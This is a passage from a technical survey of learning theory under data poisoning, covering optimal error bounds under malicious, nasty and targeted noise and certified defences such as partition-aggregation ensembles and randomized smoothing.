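When D is known, Blanc's learner computes, for each hypothesis c in H, how many corruptions the adversary must have made if c were the target. It counts labels that contradict c and any surplus, compared with D, of a recognisable kind of input. The learner then looks for a randomised hypothesis whose error against each c is no larger than the corresponding share of corruptions, up to ε. For the true target, that share is at most about η. A trusted unlabelled sample can replace full knowledge of D, although it needs on the order of d/ε⁴ inputs. So a hospital with reliable patient records but unreliable diagnoses could use the records to reduce the best guaranteed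 error from 3η/2 to η. Blanc gives no efficient algorithm for this case and leaves finding one as an open problem.

### The learner for malicious noise

The learner has to perform well on the clean examples without knowing which ones they are. Blanc solves this by asking for a guarantee against every hypothesis in H at once. For a hypothesis c, let W(c) be the number of examples in S' whose recorded label c gets wrong. Let M(c, h) be the expected number of mistakes that the learner's randomised hypothesis h makes on the examples that c gets right. The learner looks for an h with

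M(c, h) ≤ W(c)/2 for every c in H.

The true target is one of these hypotheses. It gets every clean example right, so W is at most ηn, and h makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the clean examples. Dividing by the number of clean examples, (1 − η)n, gives an average error of at most half of η/(1 − η). Under malicious noise, the clean examples are still a fair sample of D, so the test error is about the same.

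The same h also gives the 3η/2 bound for nasty noise. It makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the clean examples the adversary kept and at most ηn on those it replaced.

It remains to show that such an h exists. Up to a constant factor, Blanc's loss is L(c, h) = 2M(c, h) − W(c), and h needs a loss of at most zero against every c. For a fixed c, the loss is linear in the probabilities that h assigns, so Blanc can apply von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which an opponent picks c and the learner picks h. The theorem lets the learner choose h after seeing the opponent's probability distribution μ over H. If the learner can bring the average loss to at most zero for every μ, then some single h works against every c.

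Given μ, let v be the probability that a hypothesis drawn from μ labels x as 1, and let p be the probability that h does. An example (x, 1) adds 2v(1 − p) − (1 − v) to the average loss, and an example (x, 0) adds 2(1 − v)p − v. Neither is positive if

1 − (1 − v)/(2v) ≤ p ≤ v/(2(1 − v)).

The upper limit exceeds the lower one by (2v − 1)²/(2v(1 − v)), which is never negative, so a suitable p always exists. For example, if 60% of the hypotheses under μ label x as 1, p can be anywhere between two-thirds and three-quarters.

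Drawing one hypothesis from μ and using its label would give p = 0.6, which is too low. Drawing seven and taking the majority gives p = 0.71. Blanc's learner draws seven with probability 16/19 and one otherwise. This gives p = 0.69 here and stays within the limits for every v. Majorities of seven hypotheses from H have a VC dimension of order d, so the required sample size remains of order d/ε².

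The learner can search efficiently if it can run ERM on H. It starts with any hypothesis as μ and forms h from it. It then uses ERM with weighted examples to find the c with the largest loss. In this step, examples whose recorded labels h is likely to get wrong have up to three times the weight of those it gets right. If the loss is too large, the learner shifts μ towards c and repeats these steps. On the order of 1/ε rounds are enough.

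### Mixtures from H alone and the lack of a universal learner

ERM always returns a member of H, and no deterministic hypothesis has a better worst-case guarantee. Randomised learners cannot always reach their optimum by mixing members of H. Blanc shows this with a class of VC dimension 1, in which each hypothesis labels exactly one of ten inputs 1 and the rest 0. The learner sees all ten inputs equally often, always with the label 0.

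With η = 0.1, a malicious adversary can produce this data whichever of the ten hypotheses is the target. D covers only the nine inputs that the target labels 0, and the adversary inserts the tenth with a false 0. In any mixture of the ten hypotheses, at least one has a weight of 10% or less. If that one is the target, the others have at least 90% of the weight, and each of them mislabels one of the nine inputs. The mixture's error is therefore at least 0.9/9, or 10%, compared with an optimum of 5.6%. By contrast, the majority vote of any three different hypotheses in the class labels everything 0, which is correct on all nine inputs. For label-only noise, a similar construction gives any mixture an error of at least 18%, compared with an optimum of 10%.

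ERM is also optimal under all of these noise models when hypotheses have to be deterministic. No single randomised learner achieves both the malicious optimum and the label-only optimum. Suppose one input x\* makes up 15% of the data, with two-thirds of its copies labelled 1 and one-third labelled 0, and all other inputs are unambiguous. Two histories could explain these data:

- The true label is 1, and a malicious adversary with η = 0.05 inserted all the 0s. To reach the malicious optimum, the learner must label x\* 1 with probability at least 3/4.
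- The true label is 0, and a label-only adversary with η = 0.1 flipped two-thirds of the copies. The learner's error is then 15% times the probability that it answers 1, so that probability must be at most 2/3.

No probability satisfies both conditions, and more data would not distinguish the two histories. Someone who knows how the data could have been corrupted can choose the appropriate learner. Without that knowledge, one can still use the learner for malicious noise, which guarantees an error of about 3η/2 under nasty noise and therefore under label-only noise. At η = 0.1, its guarantees are 5.6% under malicious noise and 15% under the other two, all better than those of ERM. Blanc's condition for the label-only optimum is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a property from the study of fairness.

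### Whether it helps the adversary to see the sample

A nasty adversary sees the whole sample before choosing its corruptions, while an agnostic one must choose them before seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this difference matters little if the learner can collect much more data. Their result covers every kind of corruption in which each change uses up part of a limited budget, including label flips, replacements, insertions and deletions.

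Blanc and Valiant collect m examples, pick n of them at random, and run the original algorithm on those n. The adversary can see all m examples but does not know which ones the algorithm will use. They prove that the probability of any outcome, such as a large error, is then at most ε higher than if the adversary had committed in advance and the algorithm had received n examples directly.

An extreme case illustrates the proof. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. If it sees the sample, it can flip whichever label is in the minority, making the data all 0s or all 1s with equal probability. Independent examples from a single corrupted distribution can't reproduce this pattern, but an adversary who tosses a coin beforehand and commits to "always 0" or "always 1" can reproduce it exactly. Blanc and Valiant show that, after the learner picks its random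 subset, every attack by an adversary who sees the sample closely resembles a random choice among attacks fixed in advance. At least one of those fixed attacks must do as much damage as their average.

The theorem requires a large sample, with m of order n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴, where k is the number of forms an example can take after corruption, including the unchanged one. For flips of a binary label, k = 2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula then gives about half a trillion examples, ignoring the constant factor, so it is of little help in choosing a sample size in practice.

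Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating how many of N possible items a uniform distribution covers when an adversary can delete examples. The learner needs about √N examples against an adversary who commits in advance, but about N against one who sees the sample. Researchers have found similar sharp separations in mean testing, where a task that needs n examples against the first kind of adversary needs about n^(4/3) against the second. This gap is compatible with an equivalence up to a power of n.

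Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private does not make learning much more robust. This supports Barreno and colleagues' doubts about secret training sets, at least for learners who can obtain the extra data.

### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient learners

After Blanc and Valiant's result, one important remaining difference between malicious and nasty noise is that a malicious adversary can only add false examples, while a nasty one can also remove clean ones. If running time doesn't matter, this changes the error by at most a constant factor, because searching H for the best fit achieves an error of order η in both models. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Guy Blanc and three colleagues ask how much the difference matters to efficient learners, whose running time is polynomial in the length of an input.

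The answer depends on whether the learner has to handle every D. If it does, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise at rate η yields an efficient learner with error at most 1.01(τ(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. Ignoring the factor of 1.01, this bound is 2η for the deterministic optimum τ = η/(1 − η) and 3η/2 for the randomised optimum. Blanc's lower bound for nasty noise shows that the added error cannot be smaller in general.

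The proof starts with an adversary who commits in advance to a distribution within total variation distance η of the clean one. This adversary removes some of the clean probability and adds some false probability. Removing part of D leaves another distribution over inputs with correct labels, so a learner that works for every D also works for that one. The additions are ordinary malicious noise. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling then extends the result to an adversary who sees the sample.

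Making failure very unlikely is unexpectedly difficult when the data is poisoned. With clean data, one can split the sample into parts, train a hypothesis on each, and choose the one that does best on a part held back for testing. A nasty adversary can coordinate its corruptions across all the parts, so the hypotheses are no longer independent of the test data. The authors show that this standard method can fail, and they prove that a different procedure works.

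If the learner only has to succeed on one fixed distribution, the noise rates that efficient learners can tolerate under the two models can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses uniformly distributed inputs and assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most of modern cryptography relies on it. For any ratio r, there are a class of functions and a noise rate η for which an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% under nasty noise at rate η/r.

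Each function in the class used in the proof has a secret key. The labels of some inputs spell out a codeword that determines the key, with each bit repeated many times. The labels of the remaining inputs look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can attack a bit of the codeword by inserting copies of the relevant inputs with the opposite label. The learner then sees both labels on the same input and knows that someone has tampered with that bit, but not what its original value was. A nasty adversary can replace the original examples, which changes the bit without leaving a contradiction.

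The construction uses a code that tolerates many missing bits but whose codewords contain very few 1s. Under malicious noise, the learner narrows the codeword down to a short list and tests each candidate on the remaining inputs. Under nasty noise, the adversary needs only a small budget to change every 1 to a 0. The learner then sees only 0s, whatever the codeword was, so it cannot recover the key.

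This class is artificial, and the authors also identify a broad family of learners for which the gap is small. These learners ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the pair (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the training set never changes their output. For instance, a learner that uses the data only to estimate correlations between labels and functions of the inputs has this property, because the two examples cancel out.

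If such a learner is efficient and succeeds under malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, then an efficient learner for the same class and distribution can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error. A malicious adversary can imitate one replacement by a nasty adversary by inserting two examples. The first contradicts the original example, so the learner ignores both it and the original. The second is the false example that the nasty adversary would have substituted. The factor of two therefore reflects the difference between counting a replacement as one change and counting it as a deletion plus an insertion. This factor provably cannot be improved if one-way functions exist.

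Ignoring contradictions can discard useful information. In the class with the hidden key, the learner succeeds under malicious noise because contradictory pairs show where the adversary has interfered. The paper leaves open whether this happens for any class that someone would want to learn in practice.

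## Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

Under poisoning, a learner with a small average error can still get almost any chosen prediction wrong. Suppose an island has 200 equally common kinds of papaya, H can label them in every possible way, and the adversary may replace 1% of a sample of 100,000. The adversary can then replace 1,000 examples, and each kind has about 500. ERM's test error is at most about 2%, or four of the 200 kinds. But an adversary who knows which papaya the newcomer will eat next can replace all the examples of that kind with mislabelled copies, and ERM will get it wrong. This works for any of the 200 kinds because the adversary corrupts the data after learning the target.

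Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, gave a general definition of this game. In the version with a fixed share η, it has five steps:

1. The adversary chooses a distribution D.
2. Chance draws a sample S of n examples and a test example (x, y), all independently from D.
3. The adversary sees both S and (x, y) and replaces up to ηn examples, which produces S'.
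4. The learner trains on S' without knowing x.
5. The learner fails if its hypothesis gives x a label other than y.

The targeted error is the probability of failure. Here the adversary can prepare a different corrupted dataset S' for each test input, whereas under nasty noise it must use the same one for all of them.

A learner's targeted error is at most its error on clean data plus its instability, the probability that some permitted S' changes its prediction on x. The learner needs to keep both small. ERM in the papaya example is accurate but unstable, while a learner that always answers 0 is perfectly stable but wrong on every point labeled 1.

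Gao and colleagues proved that if the adversary's share η shrinks to zero as the sample grows, every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable. They also showed, for linear classifiers, that the learner cannot always drive the targeted error to zero if η stays constant. In their experiments, models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

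### Why the error grows with the VC dimension

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the optimal targeted error in the realizable case is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the constant share of training points the adversary can corrupt. The optimal average error under nasty noise is at most 2η, however large d is.

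Their lower bound uses one common input and d − 1 rare ones, each with probability η/2. With η = 1%, d = 11 and n = 10,000, each of the ten rare inputs appears about 50 times, and the adversary can replace 100 examples. If the target is rare, the adversary replaces every copy of it with the common input. The other examples don't reveal the target's label, because H contains a hypothesis for every labelling of the rare inputs. For at least one labelling, the learner therefore gets at least half of the rare targets wrong. Rare inputs make up 5% of the population, so the targeted error is at least 2.5%. With d = 101, they make up half of the population, and the error is at least 25%.

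An adversary who did not know the target could flip half the labels of only four rare inputs before running out of budget. A targeted adversary only has to attack the target, and since any rare input could be the target, all of them are at risk.

This attack works only if the inputs are rare. If D were spread evenly over d inputs, the adversary could replace only a share dη of the target's copies. If that share were below one half, most copies would still carry the correct label, and the learner could predict the majority label.

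For the upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues divide the training data into about 7ηn blocks, train a hypothesis on each, and predict by majority vote. With n = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, there are 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can replace 100 examples, so it can corrupt at most 100 blocks, or one-seventh. If fewer than one-sixth of the hypotheses would misclassify x without the attack, fewer than one-third misclassify it after the attack, so the majority vote is still correct.

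The remaining step is to bound the chance that at least one-sixth of the clean hypotheses are wrong about x. A suitable learner has an expected error of at most 7dη on a block of this size, which is 0.7% times d here. By Markov's inequality, the chance is at most six times that, so the targeted error is at most 42dη. For d = 2, this upper bound is 8.4%, while the paper's lower bound of dη/32 is about 0.006%. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

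Smaller blocks give worse hypotheses, but larger blocks leave fewer voters, so the adversary can spoil a larger share of them. The best block size is of order 1/η, which does not depend on n, so collecting more data adds voters without improving them.

A majority vote of hypotheses from H may not belong to H, which matters when someone needs a simple rule that people can inspect. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues obtain a single linear rule with targeted error at most 20d³η, and they leave open whether the cubic dependence on d is necessary.

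### The poisoned coin

In the agnostic case, damage is the learner's error minus that of the best hypothesis in H. The simplest example has one input and two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". The labels are independent tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability p. The adversary sees the n tosses in the sample and the one the learner must predict, then changes up to ηn tosses in the sample. Without an attack, a learner that knew p would be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

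Suppose the coin is fair, n = 10,000 and η = 1%, so the adversary can make 100 changes. If the learner predicts the majority label, the adversary only has to make the majority disagree with the target toss. The majority already disagrees half the time, and in the other half 100 changes are nearly always enough to reverse it. The learner's error rises from 50% to about 98%.

If the learner now draws 101 of the tosses at random and predicts their majority, the adversary has changed only one of the drawn tosses on average, which matters only if the vote is nearly tied. The error rises to about 58%. A larger subsample would make the learner more accurate on clean data but easier to manipulate. A size of about 1/η balances these two effects, with an excess error of order √η.

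Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this order. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner answers 1 after training on clean tosses with bias p. With η = 1%, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- At p = 40%, answering 1 gives an error of 60% when 40% is possible. If F(40%) is above 25%, the excess error is therefore more than 5 percentage points without any attack. The same is true if F(60%) is below 75%.
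- Otherwise, F rises by at least 50 points between p = 40% and p = 60%. Divide this range into ten steps of 2 points. On at least one step, F must rise by 5 points or more.
- Suppose this happens between 50% and 52%. The adversary chooses a coin with p = 51%. If the target toss is 1, it changes about 1% of the sample so that the data look like tosses of a 50% coin. If the target is 0, it makes them look like tosses of a 52% coin.
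- The learner is now less likely to answer 1 when 1 is correct and more likely to do so when 1 is wrong. The excess error is at least half the rise in F, or 2.5 points.

In general, there are about 1/√η steps, so F must rise by an amount of order √η on at least one of them.

A class of VC dimension d contains d such coins. Suppose d = 10, n = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, and each example is a toss of one of the ten coins, chosen at random. The adversary can still change 100 tosses, but only about 10,000 of the 100,000 tosses are of the target coin. If the adversary changes only those, it corrupts about 1% of them, which is dη. The excess error is then of order √(dη), here 10%, compared with about 3% for √η.

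This reduction has a gap because the adversary must choose all ten biases before it learns the target. If the biases followed a pattern, the learner could work out the target coin's bias from the others. The adversary in the proof therefore draws each bias independently from the same distribution, so the other coins give the learner no information about the target's bias. This distribution puts half its weight on evenly spaced values around 1/2 and the rest on two values just beyond them.

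More data does not remove the excess, because for any learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

### A learner that weights hypotheses by their loss

Chornomaz and colleagues match this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, with a randomised learner. For a finite class of k hypotheses, the learner picks h with probability proportional to e^(−tL(h)), where L(h) is the share of the training set that h gets wrong and t = √(ln k/η). ERM corresponds to an infinite t.

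Replacing ηn examples changes each L(h) by at most η, so it multiplies each weight by at most e^(tη) and each probability by at most e^(2tη). The probability of predicting 1 on x then moves by at most 4tη, or 4√(η ln k). This is the same kind of bound as group privacy, and the learner's rule is the "exponential mechanism" from differential privacy. The drawback is that the learner sometimes picks a worse hypothesis, though its expected training error exceeds the lowest in H by at most (ln k)/t, which is √(η ln k).

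For the two constant hypotheses and η = 0.01%, t is about 83. If "always 0" has a training error of 49% and "always 1" has 51%, the learner picks "always 1" with probability 16%. An adversary using its whole budget can change that probability by only about 0.2 percentage points.

If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite one. It draws a random subsample of order √(d/η) examples and keeps one hypothesis for each way H can label them. With d = 10 and η = 0.001%, the subsample contains 500 examples, and the chance that the adversary has tampered with any of them is at most about 1%. The learner then applies the exponential weights to a separate half of the data.

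The resulting excess error is at most 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), and the lower bound is √(dη)/36. The upper bound is below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. The theorem therefore shows how the error grows but gives no useful guarantee at the noise rates in the examples above.

### Why publishing the random bits need not help

The learner has to keep its random bits secret, because an adversary who knew which 101 tosses it would draw could change 100 of them and control the vote. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomised learner can use its random bits in a different way that does not require secrecy.

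For any randomised learner, let A(S', x) be the probability that it answers 1 on input x after training on dataset S'. A new learner draws a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it for every dataset and every input. It computes A(S', x), then answers 1 if r ≤ A(S', x) and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the correct label is 1, the clean data give A = 70%, and the adversary can bring A no lower than 65%. If the adversary cannot see r, the learner is wrong with probability 35%. If the adversary can see r, an attack changes the answer only when r is between 65% and 70%. When r is below 65%, no permitted attack is strong enough, and when r is above 70%, the learner is wrong even without an attack. The learner is therefore wrong whenever r is above 65%, which again has probability 35%. Knowing r gives the adversary no advantage because the same attack is best for every value of r.

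The attack on deterministic learners does not carry over to this setting, even though the learner is a deterministic function of the data once r is public. The attack requires a coin whose bias is close to the point where the learner switches its answer. That point depends on r, and the adversary has to choose the coin before the learner draws r.

### How badly deterministic learners can fail

Hanneke and colleagues state in their abstract that an attack can raise any deterministic learner's error to at least twice the optimum. Chornomaz and colleagues say the same work shows that an attack can drive the error close to 1. Both statements follow from one theorem about the coin problem.

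A deterministic learner that trains on clean tosses of a coin with bias p answers 1 with a probability that varies continuously with p. This probability is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, since a learner that contradicts unanimous data is wrong without any attack. It therefore equals one half at some bias q between 0 and 1. If the adversary chooses a coin with bias q, each answer is equally likely on clean data. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand's, the adversary can then get the answer it wants with probability at least 1 − 1/n by changing at most √(n ln 2n) tosses, so the learner's error is at least 1 − 1/n. For n = 10,000, that is about 315 changes, or 3% of the data.

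The optimum for this coin is min(q, 1 − q), which is at most one half, so an error near 1 is at least about twice the optimum. It is about twice the optimum when the optimum is near one half, as it is for majority vote. A learner that switched its answer at q = 30% would do worse, because its error would be near 100% when 30% was possible.

Deterministic learners can still be useful when labels are noisy. Hanneke and colleagues also give one whose targeted error is at most a constant times the optimal error, plus a term of order dη. The constant must be at least 2, so the guarantee is meaningless when the optimal error is near one half, but it can be useful when the best hypothesis is wrong only 1% of the time.

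### Attacks from concentration of measure

Talagrand's inequality, an example of concentration of measure, implies that in a space of many independent draws, any set of samples that is not extremely improbable lies within a small Hamming distance of almost every sample. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this to construct a targeted attack on any deterministic learner, for any classification problem.

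Fix an input x, and let ε be the probability that the learner gets x wrong after training on a clean sample. The samples that cause this mistake form a set of probability ε. When the adversary receives a sample, it looks for a member of this set nearby and substitutes it. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that a budget of

√(n · ln(1/(εγ)))

replacements raises the probability of a mistake on x to at least 1 − γ.

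Raising this probability from 1% to 99% takes about 304 replacements (3% of the data) when n = 10,000, and about 3,035 (0.3%) when n = 1,000,000. Every replacement is correctly labelled, so relabelling the data by hand would not expose the attack. The same argument works for any bad property of the hypothesis, such as a high overall error, that occurs with non-negligible probability on clean data.

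The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently and that the adversary sees the whole training set before changing any of it. The second assumption matters a great deal because in earlier attacks of this kind, the adversary had to decide on each example without knowing the later ones, and could raise the error only in proportion to the share of examples it corrupted. The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but not that an adversary can find them quickly. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) later gave attacks that run in polynomial time when ε is not negligible.

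This attack is compatible with the upper bound of 42dη, even though about √n replacements are a vanishing share of the data, because ε can differ for every input and every learner. When a learner takes a vote over many blocks, about half of the hypotheses must be wrong together for it to make a mistake on a typical input, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks. If ε is e^(−n/100), for example, the formula gives a budget of at least n/10, a constant share of the data. Hanneke and colleagues point out that work on these attacks shows how to amplify the error on a particular input but does not address what fraction of the population is vulnerable. The attack is most damaging on inputs that the learner is already more likely to get wrong.

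### Predictions that come with a guarantee

Even when the targeted error is small, the user does not know which predictions to trust. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a learner that outputs a label and a robustness level η_x for each input x. The label must be correct if the true rule belongs to H and the adversary has replaced at most a share η_x of the training set, even if every replacement was aimed at x. If the learner cannot guarantee anything, it abstains.

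In the realizable case, if the adversary has replaced at most 29 of 1,000 examples, the true rule makes at most 29 mistakes on S'. The learner therefore considers every hypothesis in H with at most 29 mistakes. If they all give x the same label, that label must be correct.

The learner can perform this check with ERM, without listing the hypotheses. It runs ERM once on S' with 1,001 added copies of (x, 0) and once with 1,001 copies of (x, 1), which forces the resulting hypothesis to give x the chosen label. Suppose the best hypothesis that labels x as 1 makes 4 mistakes on S', and the best one that labels it 0 makes 30. The learner then predicts 1 with a robustness level of 2.9%. If the two mistake counts were equal, it would abstain.

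An adversary within the budget cannot make this learner confidently wrong, but may be able to make it less confident. Balcan and colleagues show that the learner stays confident at level η, whatever the adversary does, on exactly those inputs where the true rule agrees with every hypothesis that differs from it on at most a share 2η of the clean sample.

No learner with the same guarantee can cover more, for the same reason that deterministic hypotheses cannot achieve error below 2η under nasty noise. If a hypothesis h' differs from the true rule on x and on a fraction 2η of the sample, the adversary can relabel half of the examples on which the two disagree, and both rules then fit the data equally well.

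Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner stays confident on over 80% of inputs when 1% of a large training set is poisoned, for linear separators through the centre of a nine-dimensional ball with inputs spread uniformly over it. A user who has only the corrupted data S' can estimate this confident region before deployment, because it includes every input that all hypotheses with an error rate of at most 3η on S' label the same way.

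This guarantee is stronger than a certificate that a prediction would not change. A learner that always answers 0 can certify that no attack will change its predictions, but it cannot guarantee that they are correct.

This guarantee assumes that H contains the true rule. In the agnostic case, which drops that assumption, Balcan and colleagues guarantee only that if the adversary causes a mistake on x, every hypothesis in H with low error would have made the same mistake. A richer class is more likely to contain the true rule but leads to more abstentions. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, note that the learner must abstain whenever two hypotheses fit the training set perfectly and disagree on x. A very flexible class nearly always contains such a pair, so the learner nearly always abstains and the original guarantee becomes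 vacuous. Blum and Saless propose a regularised definition that allows meaningful guarantees for these classes.

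## Certificates that a prediction cannot change

Balcan and colleagues' learner can guarantee a correct prediction only if H contains the true rule. A certificate guarantees only that tampering within a stated limit would not have changed the prediction. This guarantee requires no assumption about the true rule or the source of the examples, so researchers can prove it for neural networks, one test input at a time.

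### Certified radius and certified accuracy

Take a learner A, a test input x and a distance d between datasets. The certified radius of x is the largest r for which

A(S', x) = A(S, x) for every S' with d(S, S') ≤ r.

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) give this definition for label flips, but it works for any distance. A certificate is a proved lower bound on the radius, and an exact certificate equals the radius. If the certificate is 9 label flips, the adversary must flip at least 10 labels to change the prediction.

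The defender has only the corrupted dataset S' and computes the certificate from it. This works because the distances are symmetric. If S' is within the certified distance of S, then S is also within that distance of S', so training on S would have given the same prediction.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test examples that the learner labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. At r = 0 it is the clean accuracy, and it never increases as r grows. The median certified robustness is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

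On a test set with two equally common labels, a learner that always answers 0 has a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius.

### One vote for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), makes the certificate a matter of counting votes:

1. A fixed hash function turns each training example into a whole number, which assigns the example to one of k parts.
2. The learner trains one model on each part.
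3. Each model predicts a label for the test input.
4. The learner outputs the label with the most votes. If there is a tie, the label with the smaller index wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting an example changes only one of the k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values. Training must also be deterministic, since otherwise an unchanged part could produce a different model, so they fix the random seed and the order of the examples.

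Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning label c, and n_c' the number for a rival c'. One insertion or deletion changes at most one vote. At worst, it moves a vote from c to c', which closes the gap by two. After ρ changes, c has at least n_c − ρ votes and c' has at most n_c' + ρ. The prediction is safe if c is still ahead, or if the two are level and c has the smaller index. This gives the certificate

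ρ = ⌊(n_c − max (n_c' + t_c'))/2⌋,

where the maximum is over all rivals, t_c' is 1 if c' would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 120 votes for "dog", 100 for "cat" and 30 for other animals. If "cat" has the smaller index, the certificate is ⌊(120 − 101)/2⌋ = 9. Nine changes can bring the vote to 111 against 109, but a tenth can make it 110 each, and "cat" wins the tie. If "dog" had the smaller index, it would win the tie and the certificate would be 10.

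A label flip counts as two changes in symmetric difference, so a certificate of 9 covers only four flips. If the hash depends on the label, the flipped example can move to another part and affect two models. If the hash uses only the pixels, the example stays in the same part and affects only one model, so the same vote is safe against nine flips.

### Using the images when only labels are in doubt

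If the adversary can only flip labels, the images are trustworthy, and every model can learn from all of them. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), sorts the images without their labels and deals them out to the k parts in turn, so no flip can affect the assignment. The learner then extracts features from all the unlabelled images once, and each model uses these features with the labels from its own part.

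Levine and Feizi tested both methods on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The radii below count insertions and deletions for DPA and label flips for SS-DPA.

| Data and method | Parts | Median radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
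| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, so large radii require many parts. But more parts leave less data for each model. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 cuts each model's share from 1,000 images to 200, and DPA's median radius falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, DPA gets fewer than half of the test images right, so it has no median radius.

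SS-DPA largely avoids this problem because its models need labels only to name features they already have. With 250 parts, its median radius is 124, which is almost the maximum. For at least half of the test images, therefore, the prediction is correct and at most one of the 250 models disagrees with it.

### Run-off votes and overlapping parts

DPA ignores the models that vote for neither of the two leading labels. Rezaei and colleagues added a second round, in which every model picks whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In the photograph example, suppose 25 of the 30 remaining models prefer "dog" to "cat". The second round ends 145 to 105, and the certificate rises from 9 to 19.

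The certificate must also cover attacks on the first round. The adversary could eliminate "dog" by lifting two rivals above it, or replace "cat" in the second round with an opponent that could beat "dog" more easily. In this example, any other animal starts with at most 30 votes, so lifting one past "cat" would require changing at least 35 models. Attacking the second round requires fewer changes, so the certified figure remains 19.

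Finite Aggregation, an earlier refinement of DPA, uses overlapping parts. It hashes the examples into kd buckets and sends each bucket to d of the kd models. Each example affects d models, but the hash fixes which ones, so the adversary cannot freely choose the most useful votes to change. This requires training d times as many models, each on about as much data as before.

In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues reported that adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on a set of German traffic signs. In some settings, DPA with a run-off beat plain Finite Aggregation with about 1/32 of the training compute.

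### Counting the flips that each model withstands

All of these certificates assume that one changed example can turn a model's vote to any label. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption with a calculation for label flips. For each model and each label, they find the smallest number of flips in that model's part of the training data that would make it vote for that label. They then find the combination of switched votes that overturns the result with the fewest total flips.

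When ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the leading class, DPA's rule certifies the prediction against 3 label flips. If each of the eight leading models withstands 29 flips and switches its vote at the thirtieth, the adversary must switch four models, which takes 120 flips, so the certificate rises to 119.

To find the combination that needs the least poisoning, it is enough to find the least poisoning that puts each other label ahead of the currently predicted one. If a third label ends up ahead of both, putting that label ahead directly takes no more poisoning. This reduces a seemingly intractable search to a version of the knapsack problem that can be solved in time proportional to k² for each label.

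The harder part is finding how many flips each model withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute this number exactly for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like simpler methods that compare inputs through a fixed similarity function, called a kernel. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts certified up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts did under the older rule. This challenges the belief that strong certificates require very fine partitions. For networks of ordinary width, however, they have to use looser bounds.

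Partitioning works poorly for some data, such as citation graphs, where a model classifies papers partly by their links and an adversary may alter those links too. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) finds that an earlier partition-based method's certificates against changed links guarantee worse performance than an ordinary network that ignores links and so cannot be affected by such an attack. The paper gives certificates against changes to both labels and links, and its label certificate scales to ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph.

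### Random noise on the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, hide the adversary's flips among random ones. Their smoothed classifier flips each binary training label with probability q, trains on the result and predicts. Its official answer is the label that this procedure produces more often. If that label has probability p, the answer is safe against r flips whenever

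r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

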